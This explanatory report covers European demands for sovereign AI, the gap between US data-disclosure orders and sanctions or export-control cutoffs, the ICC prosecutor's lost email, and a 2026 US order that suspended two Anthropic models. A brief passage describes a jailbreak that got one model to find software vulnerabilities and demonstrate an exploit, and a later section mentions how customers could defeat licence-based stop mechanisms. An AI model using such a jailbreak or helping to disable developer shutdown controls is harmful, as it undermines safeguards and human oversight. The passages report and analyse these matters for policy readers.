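# European demands for sovereign AI and foreign developers' power to stop or update deployed models

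## What do Europeans fear that US law could do to their AI systems?

"Sovereign AI" is a loose European term for AI that its users could keep running, and keep private, whatever a foreign government or supplier decided. Governments and regulated companies such as banks have begun to ask for it, mostly with the United States in mind, because American companies supply much of the computing their AI runs on. They fear that US authorities could demand the data a European customer entrusts to an American service, or order the company to stop serving that customer. Separate laws govern these demands and orders, and a protection against one can be useless against the other.

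Three non-EU companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the memorandum that introduces the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a draft law on cloud services. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. European armed forces also use US cloud companies. Desmarais, in *Europe's defence cloud reliance risks US 'kill switch,' think tank warns*, reports on a search of procurement notices and defence websites by the Future of Technology Institute in Brussels. The institute rated 16 European countries, including Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom, at high risk because their defence bodies buy directly from US cloud companies. It rated seven more at medium risk because a European contractor had built their systems on American technology. Its researchers call the count conservative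 because many such contracts are secret.

These figures cover cloud computing in general, but they are relevant to AI because most customers use AI models through cloud services.

### How a model reaches its user

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, set during training. Anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model without help from its developer, the company that trained it.

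Most customers never hold the model file. They have hosted access, which means they send requests over a network to a model on computers that the developer or a cloud company operates, and receive its answers. The customer's text therefore passes through somebody else's computers, and the supplier can end the service by refusing the next request.

The main alternative is to run the model on-premises, with a copy of the weights on machines that the customer controls in its own building. The supplier then sees only what the customer's system sends out. To disable that copy remotely, the supplier would need a technical means that it had built in or kept open. This ability is a remote stop. Politicians call it a "kill switch", but they also use that phrase for many other things.

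### Two powers under one name

In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, presented a package of laws meant to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. At the same press conference she singled out the US CLOUD Act as a reason American companies would struggle to meet the strictest of the new rules. In *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, Chavez (2026) objects that she conflated two powers. He uses "kill switch" for the power to disable a system by cutting off the access or updates it needs. The "long arm", which includes the CLOUD Act, is the power to make an American provider produce data it holds abroad or assist in foreign surveillance.

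Journalists also conflate access to data with loss of service. Desmarais describes the kill switch as the idea that Washington will either subpoena data in the cloud or impose sanctions, and adds that the US president can issue a subpoena under the CLOUD Act. The Act gives the president no such power. The distinction matters because a buyer might pay for encryption and still lose the service, or keep the service and never learn that an investigator had read the files.

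### Orders to hand over data

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs how American investigators can obtain messages and records from the companies that store them. For three decades, its text did not say whether it covered data stored abroad. In a narcotics case, a judge approved a warrant for data that Microsoft kept on a server in Ireland, but in July 2016 a federal appeals court held that the Act did not oblige Microsoft to disclose it. The government took the case to the Supreme Court. In March 2018, Congress passed the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data), which made the appeal moot.

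The change to the older law is a single sentence, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2713*. It requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose customer data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Swire (2020) writes in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* that this test replaces location. Storing data in Frankfurt therefore does not protect it from disclosure if the company's American parent can retrieve it.

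Whether this power was new depends on one's view of the 2016 ruling. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) presents the sentence as a clarification, notes that many other American courts had disagreed with the ruling, and lists European countries that claim similar authority. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, by the law firm CMS, describes the sentence as an extension of the older powers but agrees that they are not unique to America. In September 2025, for example, an Ontario judge ordered the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, to hand over data on servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud is seeking judicial review.

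The orders arise in criminal investigations. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* lets investigators obtain the contents of communications with a warrant if a judge finds probable cause that the account holds evidence of a specific crime. Investigators with a warrant do not have to notify the customer. For some stored contents, they can instead use a subpoena or a lesser court order, but they must then notify the customer, though they can delay the notice. They need only a subpoena for basic subscriber details, such as a name or a means of payment.

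These orders bind companies that provide communications, storage or computer processing to the public, and a hosted AI model that processes a customer's documents seems to fit that description. The company must also fall under the jurisdiction of American courts. European ownership makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The Department of Justice describes a case-by-case test in which a foreign company is more likely to fall under US jurisdiction the more it directs its business into the United States. CMS cites a paper from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre that suggests employing US nationals with access to the data might be enough.

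A provider can challenge a US order for a customer's data, but the clearest way to do so is unavailable for most European customers. It requires the foreign country to have a data-sharing agreement with the United States, which has concluded such agreements only with Britain and Australia. Where one exists, the CLOUD Act gives the provider 14 days to ask a court to quash or modify the order if it believes that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and that disclosure would risk breaking the foreign country's law. The court then weighs the interests of the United States and the foreign government, the penalties the provider would face and the importance of the data to the investigation. Meanwhile the provider must preserve the data but normally need not produce it. In *Digital sovereignty*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Burwell and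 Propp (2026) write that the EU authorised talks on an agreement in 2019 and that the Trump administration has paused them without explanation.

For a customer in France or Germany, the provider would have to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which American courts take account of foreign law. CMS knows of no cloud provider that has had to test it in court, probably because American prosecutors have seldom sought European business data. In the second half of 2024, Microsoft received 173 law enforcement requests worldwide concerning its business cloud customers. It gave American investigators content from five non-US customers whose data was stored outside the United States, none of them in the EU. Amazon reports no such disclosures since it began counting in 2020. However, Chavez notes that Microsoft's report for the second half of 2025 includes a disclosure of a European business customer's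 content. These reports give only broad numerical ranges for national security demands, so readers can learn little about them from the public figures.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government compel American providers to secretly help it surveil non-Americans abroad. A federal court authorises the programme once a year, and intelligence agencies don't need a warrant for each foreign target. According to McDaniel (2026), *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, the agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year.

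This part of the worry still applies for now, even though Congress let Section 702 expire in June 2026. Collection may continue until the court's last authorisation ends, and companies must still hand over material. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as 17 March 2027. As of 20 November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were pressing for renewal before the new Congress sits, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics were demanding major reforms, including a warrant requirement. Much of that dispute concerns Americans whose messages the agencies collect incidentally, so the reforms might change little for European customers. The agencies can also tap networks abroad under Executive Order 12333, without any provider's help.

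Encryption is the main technical defence against these orders. If only the customer holds the key, the provider can hand over only scrambled files, and the CLOUD Act creates no power to make a provider decrypt them. AI is harder to protect this way because a model needs the unscrambled text to respond to it. Chavez reports that confidential computing, which seals data off from the machine's operator even during processing, is reducing this problem for the everyday running of models but does not yet fully solve it.

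### Orders to stop serving

The US government's power to force a cutoff comes mainly from two other statutes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the Treasury Department sanction a named person or organisation, after which American firms may not do business with them. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department bar the supply of American technology based on its destination, end use or category of user, including the user's nationality. The government has used both powers. After it sanctioned the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost his Microsoft-hosted email, and in June 2026 an export-control order led the American developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models temporarily.

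Both kinds of order bind the supplier, so they can affect a European customer even if it has broken no US law and has a contract promising uninterrupted service. The contract doesn't protect the customer, because the order makes it unlawful for the supplier to keep that promise. In April 2025, Microsoft publicly pledged to contest any order to suspend its European cloud operations "using all legal avenues available", but it did not pledge to disobey the order if it lost in court. Contracts offer more protection against a supplier's own decisions. SpaceX needed no government order to limit Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service, since it controlled the service and set the terms. A customer with enforceable exit rights is better placed against that sort of decision.

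The CLOUD Act requires providers to "preserve, backup, or disclose" data, but it does not by itself shut down a model. Nothing in the disclosure rules it was added to empowers a court or prosecutor to suspend a customer's service, so the model keeps running after the provider hands over a copy of the data.

A sanction or an export control restricts supply, and its effect depends on where the model's weights are held. If the supplier hosts the model, the effect can be immediate, because the supplier can cut off access. If the customer has a copy on its own machines, the order can forbid the supplier to send updates, renew licences or provide support, but the copy remains. How long it keeps working depends on the system's design. Desmarais quotes a Swedish estimate that US cloud software would remain usable for up to 30 days after sanctions, until the licences ran out. A model that never checks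 a licence could run for much longer.

The two powers also differ in what they cover, so European ownership doesn't protect equally against both. Chavez argues that the power to demand data extends to whatever a US company can reach, while the power to cut off supply extends to services that use American inputs. A European-owned service with no American staff or customers might be well protected against data-access orders but still depend on American chips, software or models whose supply Washington can halt.

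### From surveillance to cutoffs

For a decade, the European argument was almost entirely about data. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed how much American intelligence relied on the country's technology companies. The Austrian activist Max Schrems then brought two cases that led the EU's Court of Justice to strike down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. A third arrangement, the 2023 Data Privacy Framework, survived a first challenge in September 2025, and an appeal is pending. American cloud companies responded to these concerns by offering to keep certain data on European servers.

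From 2025, more Europeans feared that the US could cut off their access to services, which storing data in Europe would not prevent. Burwell and Propp trace the change to the Trump administration's brief suspension of intelligence sharing with Ukraine early that year, which raised the prospect of a similar order to cloud providers. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders*, a paper on two workshops that the Atlantic Council held in May and June 2026, also cites Washington's demands for control of Greenland, the territory of a NATO ally. One participant spoke of a "material shift" in how European governments saw the United States. The European Commission now lists two separate dangers: foreign laws that mandate access to data, and "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" that could interrupt a service.

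The workshop participants disagreed sharply about how seriously to take the second fear. Some pointed out that individual countries had lost access to SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks arrange payments, without global finance collapsing, and they doubted that dependence on cloud or AI services would be more fragile. Others thought it a mistake to treat the risk as remote when dependence was already turning into legal leverage in the dispute over police access to data. The SWIFT comparison suggests that the wider system would survive a cutoff, but a European ministry that lost its AI supplier would be in the position of the excluded country.

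## When has a government order cut customers off?

Europeans who warn about a kill switch usually have two events in mind. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor lost access to a Microsoft email account in 2025, and Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models in June 2026. The Anthropic case is far better documented, because the company described the government's order the day it arrived and later explained what it had changed. Neither Microsoft nor the court has fully explained who disabled the prosecutor's account.

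### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC), in The Hague, is a court of last resort for war crimes, genocide and other grave crimes. The United States signed its founding treaty but never ratified it. On 6 February 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against the court. Regulations from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, cite his finding that the court's efforts to investigate or prosecute certain "protected persons" threaten US national security. *UK watchdog upholds ICC prosecutor Khan's suspension* (Quell, 2026) describes the sanctions as retaliation for the court's warrants for top Israeli officials over the war in Gaza and its investigations of US personnel in Afghanistan.

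The prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first official the US sanctioned under this order. JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026) explains that American companies and individuals may not give a sanctioned person financial, material or technological services. Those who do risk up to twenty years in prison, a fine of $1 million, or both. Khan's work email ran on Microsoft's service, so the company had to decide whether providing his mailbox to its customer, the ICC, counted as a service to him.

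In May 2025 the Associated Press, citing members of the court's staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Microsoft did not respond to the agency's request for comment.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, then denied that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the court. In heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, a spokesperson said that Microsoft had kept in touch with the court from February onwards, up to and including "excluding the sanctioned official" from its services. Techzine adds that Microsoft declined to explain "disconnection", its own word for what happened to Khan. Neither statement contradicts the claim that Khan lost his account, because both concern services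 to the court as a whole. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* reports a stronger version of the denial, in which the court itself moved Khan's email to Proton.

Microsoft made that stronger claim to the UK Parliament and then withdrew at least part of it. At a hearing of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee on 10 February 2026, an MP asked Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, about the case. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records his reply that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to terminate the service in response to the sanction. A second MP, Martin Wrigley, objected that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanction and that Khan was cut off as a result. Milward answered, "We did," then added that the court can switch its own users on and off, as Parliament's digital service can.

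Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a digest of a report in The Register, reports Microsoft's revised position that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection and never suspended services to the court. This is almost word for word what Microsoft said in 2025, and it doesn't identify who carried out the disconnection. According to the digest, Microsoft also maintains that the court made the decisions about user access. The correction therefore weakens the testimony, but in it Microsoft doesn't admit to carrying out the disconnection.

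It is no longer disputed that the United States sanctioned Khan, he lost his Microsoft account, Microsoft took part in discussions about it beforehand, and the court kept its own Microsoft services. It is still unclear who disabled the account, and the court has declined to comment. The sanction was the cause either way, because even if the court disabled the account, it did so while Microsoft faced criminal penalties for serving Khan.

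Heise online, citing the German magazine WirtschaftsWoche, reported that Microsoft's lawyers had since concluded that the company merely provides a technical platform. Customers would decide which employees may use it, and Microsoft would no longer intervene in a case like Khan's. The words "no longer" suggest that Microsoft did intervene in Khan's case, though they are a journalist's paraphrase. If the US Treasury accepted the lawyers' theory, it would protect a sanctioned official's access only as long as the official's employer was not also under sanctions.

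### What else the sanctioned officials lost

Khan also lost the use of his bank accounts in Britain, his home country. A Slovenian judge at the court lost access to Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and Booking, according to *Microsoft allegedly shared Dutch regulators' emails with US House*, a summary by the news aggregator FeedBagel. heise online's *Criminal Court* reports that suppliers restricted their work for the court because they feared the US authorities. It also reports that employees of a civil society group that helps the court find witnesses withdrew their money from American banks.

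JusticeInfo calls the wider risk overcompliance, meaning companies withdraw more than the law requires because they can't tell where the prohibition ends. Zoé Paris, of a coalition of groups that support the court, told the site that her colleagues ask daily what "material support" and "providing services" mean. The list of people to avoid also kept growing, and by the end of 2025 it included eleven of the court's officials: Khan, his two deputies and eight judges.

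The sanctions seriously disrupted the court's work but did not stop it. An Associated Press headline in May 2025 said that they had halted it. Benjamin Thorne, who studies the court's use of technology at the University of Reading, later told JusticeInfo that the prosecutor's office had slowed down in the first months but that investigations continued. American technology companies were still working with the court, but its staff began backing up evidence in case Microsoft had to leave.

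Since 2022, the prosecutor's office had built its evidence system largely on American products. It reviews documents in RelativityOne, a cloud service from a Chicago company, under a five-year contract worth $2.5 million. It stores evidence in eVault, from a company in Boston. Witnesses and governments submit material through an online portal that uses machine learning to help staff sort it. Microsoft helped design and build the infrastructure. When Khan lost his mailbox, he had to change his email address, but losing these systems would have cut investigators off from their case files.

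### Sanctions on the whole court

On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source office suite from a company that the German government set up. The court was still using Microsoft products in early 2026, and outsiders could not easily judge its progress.

In July 2026 US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to "dismantle" the threat he said the International Criminal Court posed to American sovereignty. That September the court decided to stop using all information systems owned by companies under US jurisdiction, according to *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026), a report by the Russian trade publication CNews.

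Using a European supplier did not protect the International Criminal Court from US pressure. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court because it feared US sanctions. Rubio had threatened in July to sanction organisations that work with the court, and a small European company with American customers, banks or components might not want to take that risk. The evidence that Microsoft also stopped working with the court is weaker. Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) relies on TASS, the Russian state news agency, which cites a single defence lawyer who practises at the court.

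On 9 October 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court itself on its sanctions list. Americans must now freeze any property of the court that they hold and report it to the Treasury, subject to licences and exceptions, according to the specialist blog post *October 9, 2026* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026). The State Department said it had already sanctioned 17 persons under the same executive order. Rubio said that the ban on transactions would cripple the court's ability to operate against the United States. The Associated Press reported that the sanctions cut the court off from American financial services and technology companies, and that US businesses had six months to wind down their dealings with it (Quell, 2026, *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*).

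That account leaves out a large exception, a general licence that the Treasury issued the same day as a standing permission for transactions the sanctions would otherwise forbid. According to its title, as given in OFAC's *Settlement Agreement between the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Office* (2026), the licence covers certain transactions "Related to Telecommunications and Enterprise Software" that involve the court. Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a story in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, reports that the licence lets American IT companies keep supplying, developing and maintaining business software for the court. The licence has no end date. A State Department spokesperson told the newspaper that sanctions often contain exemptions when they serve US economic and security interests.

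The US government openly wanted to cripple the court but chose to leave its business software running. Europeans who doubt that Washington would cut off a ministry's cloud services can cite this as evidence that it is reluctant to hurt American exporters. But the court now depends on a permission that its suppliers know the Treasury can revoke.

The allies' response was mostly verbal. Canada, Japan and six European countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, said they strongly disagreed. The EU has a blocking statute, a law that can forbid European companies to comply with particular foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option", but said he had spoken to the European Commission about how to enact it quickly. The statute might help with a supplier such as ProcoliX, but it would not release an American parent company from American law. Answering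 a peer's question on 3 November, the British government said it was monitoring the effects and considering practical ways to support the court (UK Parliament, *International Criminal Court*, 2026).

### The order of 12 June 2026

Nothing in the ICC case shows a government stopping an AI model. The Anthropic case does, and it took one letter.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards, which are the filters and training meant to keep a model from helping with harmful tasks. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend software against attack. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme that month, according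 to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

Within days, the US government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic first described it as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that the technique led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how an attacker could exploit one.

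Officials first tried to persuade the company. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, cites a Politico report of a day of tense calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and officials including the commerce and treasury secretaries. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also cites Politico and adds that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable from the market voluntarily.

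The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, which was 11:21 p.m. in Paris. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, the company had to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

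CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not tell Anthropic to switch the models off for everybody. But the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by removing access for all users, including Americans. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a network connection shows at most where a user is, and the order barred a French engineer in California but not an American in Paris. Anthropic's other models, such as the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

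Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. It advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. If developers adopt such controls, a future order could cut off Europeans but not Americans. Washington would then face much less pressure from American customers than it does in a total shutdown.

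### Was the jailbreak serious enough?

Anthropic complied but argued that the finding did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It said that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, so the same standard would halt almost all new releases by leading developers. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

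The company then ran the tests from Amazon's report on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

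Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it had outside support. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only months behind. Officials told Politico that they considered Amazon's findings sufficient proof, though the government at first gave Anthropic only verbal evidence. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case about this particular jailbreak. Its case is weaker as an objection to the power itself, which Anthropic did not reject. It said in the same statement that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute.

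### How the models came back

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it had made "significant progress" and could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable, as did Mythos 5 for Glasswing's foreign members.

Anthropic could not sort millions of individual users by nationality overnight on 12 June, but for this partial return it could readmit organisations from a list that the government had approved. A supplier that knows its customers by name, as most suppliers of governments and banks do, can cut off some customers and keep serving others. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* notes that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the Commerce Department's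 concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic restored the model on its own website and developer platform first. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it there, which the company promised to do as quickly as possible.

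Fable 5 came back with an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic had trained it to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report, and by the company's figures it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests than the old one during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to reject many requests that were probably innocent, to leave a margin around the dangerous ones. Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic reports, considered both extraordinarily strong.

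The classifier runs on machines that the supplier controls, so no customer had to install anything or agree to the change. A programmer in Lyon who opened Fable 5 on 1 July got the new rules along with the model.

The return also had a political price. Lutnick's second letter, which Reuters saw and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, summarises, says that Anthropic had agreed to three things:

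- to look for security risks and address them proactively;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic's announcement describes those commitments in more detail. Before it broadly releases a model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports with them before publication. It will also supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

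The reporting duties are probably the most awkward part for a European customer, because the monitoring that makes the model safer to release also makes it less private. Before the order, Anthropic already required Fable customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Neither that policy nor the commitments give officials a general right to read what customers type. But a US warrant could reach the retained text, and patterns of misuse that Anthropic finds among foreign users may now end up with the American government.

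A government can also restrict access without a formal order. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners after a request from the administration, which approved the list of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that he did not think the process was optimal. The episode attracted less attention because European customers did not lose access to anything they already had, but they had no more say in it than Anthropic's customers did.

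### Europe's reaction

European politicians treated the Anthropic order as proof that they had been right. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister and 2027 presidential candidate, called it a wake-up call and said a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said a foreign government had switched off the model while British researchers were studying it, companies were testing it and hospitals were piloting it. Some European lawmakers used the phrase "kill switch". French leaders urged their government to speed up its support for Mistral, a French AI developer.

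Diplomacy had little visible effect. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the British prime minister's office asked the White House to exempt the United Kingdom and was told there was "zero chance". The EU opened its own talks with the White House, partly out of concern for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. The Next Web is inconsistent about what ENISA lost. It describes the agency as still negotiating for access to Mythos days before the order, but also lists it, along with NATO, among the organisations cut off. The controls ended for all countries at once, five days after the article appeared. In his letters, Lutnick credits Anthropic's work with the US government and gives no sign that European pressure made a difference.

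The order applied to all foreign nationals, not Europeans in particular. The stated worry was that hostile users might get past Fable's safeguards. The British request shows that allies got no exception. Some find this more worrying than a deliberate threat, because a government can try to stay on good terms with Washington but can do nothing about a dispute between Washington and an American company over a software test.

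The practical damage was also smaller than the speeches imply. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have built anything essential on it, and Opus 4.8 was available throughout. Cutting off a model that a hospital had used for two years would be more serious. The Commission had proposed its technological sovereignty package earlier in June, so the order did not start Europe's legislative effort. But it gave the package's supporters an example of an AI model being cut off, rather than an email account whose fate the parties still dispute. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, concluded only that companies should add the loss of an AI model to the failures they plan for.

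### When the sanctions were European

Foreign laws, as well as American ones, can lead an American supplier to cut off a customer. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by the Russian state company Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara, whose staff lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts. Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of EU sanctions, that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension, and that Microsoft was denying it access to data and tools it had paid for.

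European ministries fear that a US government order could cut off their services, and EU sanctions put Nayara in a similar position. Microsoft, its supplier, had business in the EU to protect, and Nayara's own government had not imposed the sanctions. The case also shows that a supplier may reverse its decision faster than a government would. Nayara took Microsoft to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them, while the EU sanctions remained in force.

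## How does a developer stop or update a model, and when does it lose that power?

Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 by refusing requests, because it or its cloud partners ran every copy. It could not have stopped a readable copy on a French bank's own servers this way. In many arrangements between these two, the customer holds the machine but the developer keeps something the copy needs.

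A developer can stop a copy remotely only if all of these conditions hold:

- The copy depends on something that the developer controls, such as a server, a key or a licence.
- The customer cannot replace or bypass that thing in time to keep the copy running.
- The developer's signal reaches the copy, or the copy shuts down when an expected signal fails to arrive.

A ministry that can replace a model depends less on its developer, but the developer can still stop the model. If the ministry loses an American model and switches to a French one the next morning, it has coped with the cutoff, but the American copy has still stopped. If its engineers instead delete the licence check from the American copy, that copy keeps running.

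A developer can stop a deployed model by revoking its licence or by letting the licence expire. Expiry has the advantage that it needs no connection on the day of the stop. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents through contracts, describes both methods for AI agents' credentials. Other companies' systems would refuse to deal with an agent once they learned that its owner had revoked its credential, or once the credential had expired. The agent might still be running, but it could no longer complete a transaction.

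How quickly the developer can stop a copy then depends on the length of its licence. Suppose a licence lasts 30 days. If the copy renews it every night, the copy will run for another 29 to 30 days after the developer stops granting renewals. If the copy renews only on the last day, it will run for another 0 to 30 days, or 15 on average. To guarantee a stop within a day, the developer would have to issue licences that last a day or less, but a one-day network failure would then also stop the model, which would give a hospital good reason to refuse such terms.

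### What a copy can depend on

A hosted copy depends entirely on the developer or cloud company, which can stop it at the endpoint, the network address where customers send requests. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, divides a proper off-switch into four documented procedures: slowing access, suspending one customer, retiring a model version with notice, and shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe. It found that four vendors offered this in part. OpenAI, for instance, publishes retirement dates and emails customers in advance. Customers can't bypass any of these steps because they don't have the weights to run the model elsewhere.

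A supplier can use user accounts to lock out one person or organisation while leaving the model running for everyone else. Staff can also lose access to a model on the customer's own machines if they log in through an American company's identity service and that company blocks their accounts. The customer can remove that dependence fairly easily by running its own login system, but it has to do so before the cutoff.

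An expiring licence is reliable only if the customer cannot tamper with it. On an ordinary server, the customer's engineers can edit the program that checks the date, or set the clock back. This would probably break the contract, but a ministry that has just lost a vital system may do it anyway. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying licences to a security chip in the device, so that nobody could move licensed weights to another machine. Its authors believed the idea was new, which suggests such licences were not yet common for AI models.

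Withholding updates takes effect more slowly. A copy that no longer receives them keeps answering, but known flaws go unfixed and newer software may stop working with it. A supplier can also use an open update channel to stop the model, because if it can install a repair without asking, it can install a version that does not run. Google sells its on-premises cloud in connected and air-gapped versions. According to *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026), Google manages the software on the connected version, even though the customer owns the hardware, while the air-gapped version has no outside connection.

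Decryption keys give a developer the strongest hold over a copy on somebody else's machine.

### Encrypted weights on the customer's machine

Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Some mathematical methods can compute on encrypted data, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, judges them too immature for large models. Confidential computing relies on hardware instead. The processor sets aside a sealed area, called an enclave, and encrypts its memory with keys that the machine's operating system has no access to, so the weights are readable only inside the enclave.

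The developer also needs to know that it is sending the key to a real enclave and not to a program that will copy the weights. The hardware answers this with attestation, a signed record of the chips and software in use. The chip company NVIDIA sets out the sequence in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, which reduces to these steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, signs the program that will run them and sets the conditions for releasing the key.
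2. The customer's machine starts that program in an enclave, which requests the key.
3. The machine produces signed evidence about its processor, graphics chips and software. The evidence includes a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old approval.
4. A key service compares the evidence with a list of approved hardware and software. If everything matches, it sends the key to the enclave over an encrypted channel.
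5. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to answer requests.

A developer that controls the key service can refuse at step 4, but in this sequence the enclave requests the key only when it starts. Withdrawing the key blocks the next start, while a copy that is already running still has the weights in memory and could continue for months. To stop a running copy, the developer would have to write the program to request permission again every few hours and shut down if it gets none. Buyers and regulators should ask how often the copy has to check in, as well as who holds the key.

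A customer can still lose the model after withdrawal. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, a Canadian developer, explains that the enclave's keys are destroyed when it shuts down. Without access to the key service, the customer would therefore lose the model in a power failure.

#### Who holds the key

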